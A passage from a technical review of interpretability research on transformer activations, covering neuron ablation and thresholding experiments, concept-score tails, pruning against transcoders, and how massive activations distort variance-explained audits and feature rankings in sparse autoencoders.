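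The experiment ablated randomly chosen attention neurons, 10% more at each step, and was repeated with three random seeds. For text models, accuracy is the share of 100,000 tokens on which the model's top prediction was correct. For the vision transformer (ViT), it is the share of 1,000 images classified correctly. The table gives percentages, with the spread over seeds.

| Model | Neurons ablated | Accuracy before | Peak | Mean | Zero |
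| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 60.1 | 51.3 ± 0.05 | 49.7 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 60.1 | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 10.8 ± 0.3 | 9.5 ± 0.3 |
| OPT 1.3B | 90% | 55.1 | 12.8 ± 0.3 | 12.6 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 50% | 73.0 | 52.6 ± 1.3 | 51.1 ± 1.4 | 48.7 ± 3.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90% | 73.0 | 6.4 ± 0.6 | 10.5 ± 0.2 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
| ViT | 50% | 80.3 | 47.7 ± 3.6 | 48.7 ± 5.4 | 48.7 ± 2.5 |

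In Mistral, peak ablation did best, but its lead over mean ablation was small compared with the damage both caused. With half the neurons ablated, the model lost 8.8 points under peak ablation and 10.3 under mean ablation. Its loss, which also reflects how confident the predictions are, was 2.35 with the peak and 2.43 with the mean, a difference about as large as the spread across seeds.

For the vision transformer, the choice of constant made no detectable difference. The three averages were within one point of each other, while the results for a single method varied by several points depending on which neurons the seed selected.

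In RoBERTa the order reversed at 90%, where zero did best and the peak worst. The gap between them was almost five points, much larger than the spread over seeds, so noise is unlikely to be the only cause, although Pochinkov and colleagues note that the results become noisier once more than about 75% of the neurons are gone. The model was hardly working by then, and its remaining neurons were probably receiving inputs unlike those on which the peaks were measured.

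Replacing neurons' values with values recorded on random characters, random tokens or generated text did much more damage in most cases. With half of Mistral's attention neurons replaced, accuracy was between 18% and 27%. Replacing a value with an independent draw from the same distribution gives an average squared change of 2σ², twice that of mean ablation, so we would expect more damage even if the random inputs left every neuron's distribution intact. Plausible values are therefore not enough to preserve accuracy if they are unrelated to the text.

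These ablations can't test whether a neuron is Gaussian or Laplace, because the peak, the mean and zero are the same constant for any symmetric distribution with a single peak at zero. The differences in the table must come mainly from the minority of neurons that are off-centre, lopsided or two-peaked, and selecting neurons at random dilutes their effect. Ablating only the neurons whose peak is far from their mean would be a sharper test.

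### Zeroing the small values

Thresholding depends more directly on the tails, because it keeps a neuron's large values and discards the small ones. If two distributions have the same variance, the one with the sharper peak and longer tails loses less of it. Zeroing the smaller half of the values by magnitude removes 3.3% of a Laplace's variance and 7.1% of a Gaussian's, according to the formulas in *Prox* for the share of variance in the largest values. Liu and colleagues derive the Gaussian share and take its square root to get the relative error in the output of a random weight matrix. With half the values zeroed, this error is about 27% for a Gaussian, and the same calculation gives 18% for a Laplace.

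The TEAL method applies thresholds throughout a model. When an input to a weight matrix is zero, the computer can skip loading the weights that would multiply it, which saves time. TEAL sets each threshold from recorded activations rather than a fitted curve, so it works whether or not the Laplace description is accurate. The last column below gives Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Share of values zeroed | Variance removed, Laplace | Variance removed, Gaussian | Perplexity with TEAL |
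| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.87 |
| 25% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 5.94 |
| 40% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.21 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 6.67 |
| 65% | 9.0% | 16.8% | 9.06 |

TEAL's shares in the first column are averages, because each matrix gets its own level. For each block, the method starts with no zeroed values and repeatedly raises the level for whichever matrix adds the least error to the block's output. In the perplexity test, no activations are zeroed in the first half of each text. Zeroing activations on the first few tokens does more damage, probably because later tokens attend to them so strongly.

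A model can therefore lose a quarter of its small values with almost no harm, and 40% with only modest harm. At 50%, perplexity understates the damage to some abilities. Accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 78.9% on physical common-sense questions, but from 49.8% to 38.1% on school mathematics problems.

It is less clear how much of this tolerance comes from the shape of the distributions. Of the three matrices in an MLP block, the one that reads the gated neurons tolerated the most zeroing, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the neurons' Laplace-like concentration near zero. But the gate matrix also tolerated more zeroing than the up-projection matrix, although both read the same vector. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because SiLU makes negative gate inputs less important. Shape can't explain a difference between two matrices with the same input, so the way the model uses the values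 must matter too.

Comparing TEAL with CATS, an earlier method that thresholds only the gate's output, suggests how many gated neurons a model needs on each token. CATS has to zero 56% of the gated values to reach 25% sparsity across all of Llama-2-7B, which raises perplexity from 5.07 to 5.52. To reach 40% sparsity, it has to zero almost 90% of them, which raises perplexity to 43.8. TEAL reaches 40% with a perplexity of 5.22 by spreading the zeros over every matrix.

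Rotating the coordinates inside an attention head doesn't change the model, so an experiment on attention neurons could isolate the effect of the shape of the activation distribution. A random rotation should make the activations more Gaussian and equalise their variances across coordinates. Zeroing the smaller half of the values with and without the rotation would measure how much the model benefits from concentrating its activations in a few coordinates.

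### Large values as evidence of a concept

A model's ability to work without its small values does not show whether its large values are easier to interpret. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* for concept vectors, which are directions in a model's internal space that correspond to something a person can name, such as "car" or "joy". A token's score for a concept is the dot product of the token's internal vector and the concept vector.

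The experiments used three image datasets and three text datasets, with labels from people or other sources marking where each concept occurs. An appendix covers additional datasets. The models were CLIP for images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B for text and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct for both. On tokens unrelated to a concept, the concept's scores were roughly Gaussian and centred on zero. On tokens that belonged to it, the scores developed a long positive tail in deeper layers. Even at the best layer, though, only about 40% of these tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, so most remained hard to tell from the rest.

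Goldberg and colleagues then tried to detect whether a concept was present anywhere in an image or text. Their detector reports the concept if at least one token scores above a high threshold. The table compares its F1 score with those of two alternatives for the Llama model. F1 penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Dataset | Highest token | Average over tokens | Asking the model |
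| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (images) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold.

Moderate scores may still contain information despite that result. A detector that reacts to a single token needs a high threshold whatever the other tokens contain. If the threshold were at the 98th percentile of scores on unrelated tokens, a text with 100 independent unrelated tokens would have an 87% chance of triggering a false alarm. A fairer test of the moderate scores than a plain average would add up the evidence from every token, weighting each score by how well it separates the two groups.

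The paper also explains how attention could lengthen the tail. Consider an attention head that looks for a concept and writes the same concept back to the residual stream. If a token has score s, the head changes it to

new score = s + λ × (weighted average of all tokens' scores)

where the weight on a token with score sⱼ is proportional to exp(γ·s·sⱼ), and λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept. Differentiating with respect to s gives

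slope = 1 + λγ × variance

change in slope = λγ² × third central moment

The variance and the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) are both calculated using the attention weights. The slope is above 1, so small differences between tokens grow. If the scores are skewed towards high values, the third moment is positive and the differences grow faster among high-scoring tokens.

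For example, suppose nine tokens have a score of 0 and one has a score of 1, with λ = γ = 1. A token with a score near 0 attends equally to all ten, so the variance is 0.09 and small differences in score grow by 9%. A token with a score near 1 gives 23% of its attention to the high-scoring token, so the variance is 0.18 and small differences grow by 18%. The effect is limited because the third moment becomes negative once a token gives more than half of its attention to the top scorer.

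In this model, variance therefore controls how fast the scores spread out, and skew controls where they spread fastest. Goldberg and colleagues found heads of the required kind for every concept. Ablating these heads narrowed the gap between the tail and the other scores more than ablating random heads did. The theorem does not explain where the initial skew comes from.

These scores combine many coordinates, so the results don't apply directly to single neurons. Sparse autoencoder features are the closest thing to neurons in the study, and they were the exception. With them, detection worked about equally well whatever share of the tail the detector used, probably because training had already pushed most of the small values to zero.

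### Keeping only the largest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the large values of gated neurons directly. They treated each neuron as two features, one for positive values and one for negative values, because the two respond to different input directions. They compared these features with those of transcoders.

To measure interpretability, they gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten text excerpts that activated one feature, ten that activated another, and one more from either group, then asked it to classify the last excerpt. Random guessing would be right half the time. Using this test, they found that neurons match transcoder features at their highest activations but not over a wider range. For the wider range, they sorted each feature's recorded excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one excerpt from each.

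Even the full range in this test excludes the values near zero that make up most of a Laplace-like histogram, because the researchers recorded a neuron only on tokens where it was among the most active in its layer. The highest activations of almost any direction come from similar inputs, so some of the neurons' good performance may reflect the selection of extremes. Running the same test on random directions would measure this effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski believe, from informal checks, that low activations can be just as interpretable.

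Their second experiment tested whether the large values are enough to run the model. In every layer of Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the *k* most active neurons on each token, with *k* between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. If a layer's 10,240 values followed a Laplace distribution, the largest 64 would hold about 12% of the total squared activation, compared with 6% for a Gaussian, so keeping only those 64 would discard most of the variance in either case.

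They judged the result by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in each MLP's output and by how far the whole model's next-word predictions moved from the original ones, measured by KL divergence.

Without correction, the pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both FVU and KL divergence. Their FVU was above 1, worse than always outputting the mean, probably because Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output afterwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each layer to adjust the pruned output. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the FVU stayed higher. Adding a second linear map from the layer's input improved the FVU, generally to below the transcoders' level, but did not improve the KL divergence.

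One replacement can therefore reconstruct the MLP's output better than another and still give worse predictions. But the comparison favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear maps partly to reduce the KL divergence, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Giving the transcoders the same extra training would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

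Other evidence in the paper does not depend on that training. Some transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, two-thirds of the way through the model, these copies made up 8.9% of the features but 63.8% of feature activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder for a late layer scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of the neuron copies involved in arithmetic lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

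This supports *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski, found that thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. But neurons did badly in a test with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, the researchers picked the feature in the first six layers that best distinguished the pair from near misses containing only one of the words. The text that activated this feature most strongly contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

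The neurons still carried information about the pairs. In the first layer, a classifier using one neuron ranked a text with the pair above a near miss 89% of the time, and one using eight neurons did so 99% of the time. So a neuron's moderate values can help identify something that its largest values do not indicate, although the classifier may be relying on another property of the text that often accompanies the pair.

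## Audits: variance explained and principal components

In the pruning experiments, neurons with a linear correction stayed closer to Gemma's original predictions than transcoders did, but explained less of the variance. Other researchers have audited variance-based tools directly, mostly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The worst errors they found come from a few enormous values. The Laplace-like tails of ordinary neurons cause a milder problem that needs a different remedy.

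### How a near-perfect score can hide a bad reconstruction

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by subtracting the mean μ from every activation vector x. Let C be the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. For any direction v of length 1,

variance along v = vᵀCv

The first principal component, or PC1, is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

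Variance explained measures a reconstruction x̂ in the same units. It equals 1 − FVU, where

FVU = average of |x − x̂|² / average of |x − μ|²

Both averages sum squares over all coordinates, so one coordinate with a huge variance can outweigh the rest. Suppose a model has 11 coordinates and runs on 100 tokens. The first coordinate is 1,000 on the opening token and 0 on the other 99, so its variance is 9,900. The other ten each have a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. PC1 is then the first coordinate, and it accounts for 99.9% of the total variance of 9,910. The table compares three reconstructions that all copy the first coordinate exactly.

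| Reconstruction of the other ten coordinates | Variance explained, all 11 | Variance explained, other ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Misses a third of the variance | 99.97% | 67% |
| Always outputs the mean | 99.90% | 0% |

A reconstruction that captures none of the variance in the ten ordinary coordinates still explains 99.9% of the total variance. Excluding the opening token would expose this failure, because the first coordinate would then have no variance.

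In general, if w is PC1's share of the variance,

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

When the error along PC1 is negligible, the FVU outside PC1 is 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. In the example, this factor is 991.

### Massive activations in real models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found nearly the same numbers in a real model. They trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the stream has coordinates and used at most 64 features per token.

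The residual stream in these models contains massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Early MLP layers write these values, turning those tokens into attention sinks, where later attention heads can put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Only 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B had unusually long vectors, but these were enough to make PC1 dominate. The table gives results for nine of the models.

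| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Variance explained outside PC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 72% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79% |
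| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78% |

The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). In every model, the factor 1/(1 − w), where w is PC1's share of the total variance, predicted the gap between the unexplained fractions with and without PC1 to within 0.2%.

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", and their classification tests support the name. Averaged over four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, a classifier using GPT-2's full activations was 80% accurate. Removing PC1 made no difference, and a classifier using only PC1 was 38% accurate, little better than guessing.

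The models do depend on PC1, though. Replacing its value with the overall mean raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing it with the mean for the token's position barely raised the loss, so PC1 in those models mainly marks certain positions. In Qwen, the same replacement still raised the loss to 4.44.

The size of the effect also depends on text length. Delisle and Tan cut passages off at 128 tokens, so opening tokens made up a larger share of the sample than they would in long documents. For a publicly released Pythia-160M SAE, PC1's share fell from 88% with 128-token passages to 33% with 2,049-token ones. The FVU outside PC1 fell from 8.1 to 1.5 times the reported FVU.

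### Important features that do not recur

Massive activations also distort the choice of features to study. Researchers often rank an SAE's features by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan did this, then retrained the SAE from different random starting weights. They counted a feature as matched if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the retrained SAE.

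In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. In the five worst-affected models, the average for the most important features was between 43.5 and 48.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 exactly in many ways. Suppose a token has a PC1 component of 100. It could come from one feature pointing along PC1, or from two features at 60° to PC1 on opposite sides. Each of the two would contribute 50 along PC1 and 86.6 perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts would cancel. Those parts can lie along any direction perpendicular to PC1, so different runs learn different pairs.

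Removing one feature of the pair breaks the cancellation, leaving 50 along PC1 and 86.6 in a direction where the original activation was zero. The squared error is 50² + 86.6² = 10,000, the same as if both features were removed. Each feature therefore looks essential, even though neither has a meaning of its own.

Real SAEs used 38 to 106 such features, about 1% of the dictionary, and almost none recurred in another run. Removing only the part of the top features' contributions perpendicular to PC1, which leaves PC1 intact, reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, as we would expect if the damage came from broken cancellation.

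A penalty on the size of the feature values favors an aligned feature over the slanted pair, because the pair needs values totaling 200 and the aligned feature needs only 100. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error each changed by under 1%. The ranking became repeatable, but 73% of the top 50 were still features partly aligned with PC1, which help to rebuild it.

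### Bypassing the first principal component

Delisle and Tan's main remedy takes PC1 out of the SAE's job:

1. Subtract the mean from every activation and compute PC1 from a sample of 50,000.
2. For each token, measure the activation's component along PC1.
3. Subtract that component and train the SAE on the remainder.
4. When inserting the SAE into the model, add the mean and the original PC1 component back to its output.

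The bypass copies PC1 without explaining it, so understanding what PC1 does requires separate study. The bypass also uses one extra number per token. When it was limited to 63 features plus PC1, matching the standard budget of 64, it kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstruction in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

| Model | All features matched | Top 50 matched | Top 50 matched with bypass |
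| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 13% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 38% | 84% |
| Pythia-70M | 47% | 47.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

The first five models are badly affected and the two Llama models moderately. In Pythia-70M, the top features recur about as often as the rest. In the Gemma models, which have the least dominant PC1, the top features recur much more often than the rest.

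The gains in reconstruction are smaller. The FVU outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The increase in loss from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output shrank by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–11% in the other models.

For most models, then, the bypass mainly improves the choice of features. Leaving features partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking improves it nearly as much and requires no retraining. This raised the matched share of the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

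The newly selected features were sometimes more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking, but it worked 32% of the time with the fix that needs less compute and 37.5% of the time with the bypass. In Qwen, the two methods worked 4% and 2% of the time, respectively. Classifiers using 20 SAE features gained less than one percentage point on average from the bypass.

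### When variance explained is good enough

Variance explained is easy to compute because it requires only recorded activations and their reconstructions, with no labels or further runs of the model. It also has no units. Delisle and Tan still use it after removing the first principal component.

Variance explained also ranks dictionaries correctly in many cases where its value is misleading. The factor 1/(1 − w) depends on the activations, not on the SAE. For four released SAEs of different sizes and sparsities in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the FVU outside PC1 was 1.246 times the reported FVU, so both measures put them in the same order. Comparisons between models are less reliable. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAE has a higher usual score than the Gemma-2-9B SAE (99.96% against 93.3%), but the Gemma SAE explains more of the variance outside PC1 (78% against 67%).

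The score needs no correction where no component dominates. In the last block of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features had a match without a bypass. In three collections of released SAEs (Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries), the median FVU outside PC1 was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported FVU. OpenAI's ratio is this low because preprocessing centres and normalises each token's vector. The ratio for the same dictionary was 10.9 on GPT-2's original activations. The median ratio for the newer Gemma Scope 2 was 2.1.

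Even on the same activations, the ranking can fail if some methods rebuild PC1 less accurately than others. Delisle and Tan compared several ways of preparing Qwen-2.5-7B's activations for an SAE:

| Preparation | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Model's loss with SAE inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centring only (standard) | 0.040% | 32% | 2.505 |
| Bypass with 63 features plus PC1 | 0.025% | 20% | 2.465 |
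| PCA whitening | 0.096% | 20% | 2.465 |
| Normalising each token's vector | 0.059% | 47% | 2.656 |
| Training without the longest vectors | 32% | 25,300% | 2.866 |

PCA whitening rescales the principal components to make their variances more equal. It more than doubled the reported error but helped the model as much as the bypass did. An SAE trained without the longest vectors failed on them when they were reintroduced.

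The FVU outside PC1 agrees with the loss better than the reported FVU does here, but it can't replace measuring the loss. In GPT-2, whitening slightly reduced the error outside PC1 but made the model's predictions worse.

### Long vectors and cosine scores

Two SAEs can explain the same variance and still learn very different features. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, showed this by changing how an SAE decides which features are active. A standard SAE scores each feature by the dot product of its input weights w and the activation x, which is |w||x| times the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the length of x therefore doubles every feature's score. But the model normalises each activation vector before passing it to the attention and MLP blocks, which removes most of the information in its length. Swapping the directions of two tokens' vectors changed the model's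 predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths, measured by KL divergence.

Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with

score = eᵇ × |x|ᵃ × cos(x, w) + bias

where x is the activation after centring, and a and b are learned. With a = 1 this behaves like a dot product, and with a = 0 length has no effect on the cosine term. Training started at 0 and moved a to about 0.26 when all features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

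On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features and 500 million training tokens, the standard and cosine SAEs each explained about 77% of the variance. Naihin and Stambler also used sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can classify text. Over eight datasets, the best single feature was 66.7% accurate in the standard SAE and 81.3% in the version with separate exponents, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. The largest gains were in recognising human and programming languages, but the gap was still 9.1 points without those tasks. The standard SAE did better on sentiment, by 3.5 points.

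The reconstructions differed most on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. On those tokens, the standard SAE's output was 9.5 times as long as its input, and its variance explained was −184, so its squared error was 185 times the variance within that quarter. The cosine SAEs had variance explained of 0.33 and 0.25.

The −184 figure is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 77%. If a quarter of the reconstructions were all 9.5 times too long, their error alone would be at least 18 times the total variance, so the overall score would be far below zero. This conflict remains even though, as Naihin and Stambler point out, the variance within the quarter is small compared with the total.

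The two scores may have been computed on different tokens. In layer 18 of the base version of the same model, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 99% of the variance, but only 2.5% once they dropped the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors. If the overall score excluded such tokens and the quartile score included them, the two could differ this much. The failure itself is probably real, since a separately trained standard SAE scored −136 on the same test.

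Differences between the two SAEs' dictionaries help explain the probing gap. About 8,700 of the standard SAE's features had a counterpart in the cosine SAE. The other 55,800 had 86% of their activations on the longest quarter of vectors. When Naihin and Stambler restricted both SAEs to the shared features, the gap shrank to 2 points. Most of the cosine SAE's advantage therefore comes from features that the standard SAE never learned.

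The case for making cosine scores the default is weaker outside this setting. Their advantage was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use an older form of normalisation. A language model judged about 20% of individual features interpretable in every version.

### Dead features and a Gaussian formula

A coordinate with a large, nearly constant value across tokens has almost no variance, so neither PCA nor variance explained will reveal it, but it can still leave an SAE with many dead features, which never become active. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with identical settings had almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of their features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

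Before training, a feature's input splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every token, while the second, the signal, varies. If the shift is negative and larger in magnitude than any signal, the feature can never rise above zero.

For random weights in d dimensions, the shifts of different features are approximately Gaussian with standard deviation |μ|/√d. The signal has a typical standard deviation of |σ|/√d, where σ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. The outcome depends on the ratio γ = |μ|/|σ|. In 100,000 samples, a Gaussian signal reaches about 4.26 standard deviations, so

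share of features dead at the start = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian below z. The formula gives 0.001% for γ = 1 and 30% for γ = 8, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. In SAEs that keep only the top k features, others die because they never win a place.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that never rose above zero, and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top k. But the formula predicted too many dead features in some layers of the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M. In ESM3's layer 29, the largest signal along a random direction was typically 8 standard deviations from the mean, and more along some directions. The formula predicts that a feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but a few extreme inputs can activate it in this layer. At γ between about 5 and 15, the affected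 layers had 5–15% fewer dead features than predicted.

The kurtosis of individual coordinates takes little compute to measure and can indicate when the formula may be inaccurate. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the kurtosis of signals along random directions. Its correlation with the formula's error was weaker, at −0.78 in ESM3 and −0.62 in ESM2-650M, with higher kurtosis going with fewer deaths than predicted. Simon and colleagues consider the formula accurate when excess kurtosis is below about 0.3.

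A Laplace signal would typically reach 7.9 standard deviations in 100,000 samples, close to what was observed in layer 29. Yet that layer's excess kurtosis was only 1.11, compared with 3 for a Laplace distribution, so kurtosis identified the layer but did not show how far its tails reached. Replacing 4.26 in the formula with the corresponding Laplace value, 7.65, lowers the predicted death rate at γ = 8 from 30% to 17%.

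In this case heavy tails help, but the large mean causes dead features. Subtracting the mean reduced dead features at the start of training from 83% to almost none in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In Evo1, a genome model in which four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, 73% of features were still dead at the start after mean subtraction. PCA whitening eliminated these dead features. The problem matters less in practice for language models, because the researchers could train SAEs without dead features on every one they tried.

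*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes dead features to a different cause, the usual penalty on feature sizes. When dictionary directions are similar, this penalty makes the best set of active features change abruptly after small changes in the input. In a synthetic test with very similar directions, SAEs that keep only the top k features active for each input lost over 95% of their features at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41% for SAEs with a modified penalty. Similar directions can also give the data a large mean, so the two explanations may overlap.

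### Extreme values and ordinary tails need different remedies

Exponential tails alone cannot make PC1 dominate. A layer of 4,096 independent Laplace neurons with equal variances has the same covariance matrix as a layer of independent Gaussian neurons with those variances, and every direction holds 1/4,096 of the variance. PCA and variance explained use only means and covariances, so they give the same results for both layers.

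| | A few extreme coordinates or tokens | Exponential tails in many neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | One direction dominates the score, or a large mean kills features | Gaussian cut-offs and noise models misjudge rare values |
| How to check | Inspect the mean and PC1's share, with and without the longest vectors | Plot each neuron's values on a log scale |
| What to change | Subtract the mean, bypass or rescale the direction, and report it separately | Take cut-offs from percentiles, or use a curve with heavier tails |

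Kaliaperumal measured very high kurtosis in BERT's outlier channels, a sign of the problem in the left-hand column. Fitting a Laplace curve to each neuron would not solve that problem. Trimming large values to make ordinary neurons look Gaussian would discard activations the model uses, and robust measures of spread carry a similar risk.

Dropping the first token is the simplest treatment for massive activations, but it does not always work. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share only fell from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, because other tokens carry massive activations too. Removing the longest vectors is more thorough, but an audit should report how many tokens it removed and how the SAE performs on them. Otherwise, an SAE may score well even though it breaks the model whenever such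 a token appears.

A common anomaly detector fits a mixture of Gaussians to activations from normal inputs and flags new inputs that are very improbable under the mixture. The 2024 follow-up that fitted logistic curves to the residual stream suggested replacing the Gaussians with heavier-tailed curves and also modelling the small side bumps. None of the work described here reports a test of this idea.

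A value 10 standard deviations from the centre lowers the log-probability by 50 nats under a Gaussian distribution but by only about 17 under a logistic one. A detector that sums Gaussian penalties over coordinates may therefore flag one harmless extreme value and miss many small, coordinated changes.

The benefit could still be small. A mixture of Gaussians can imitate exponential tails by combining narrow and wide components. Even a single multivariate Gaussian ranks all inputs in the same order as a multivariate Student's t with the same centre and covariance, so the two flag the same inputs when their cut-offs give the same false-alarm rate. The logistic fits also describe pooled coordinates, whereas a detector requires the joint distribution of the whole vector.

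A fair test would set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate on unseen normal text and compare how many known anomalies each catches. It should include a run without massive activations, which could otherwise dominate the covariance matrix in both detectors.
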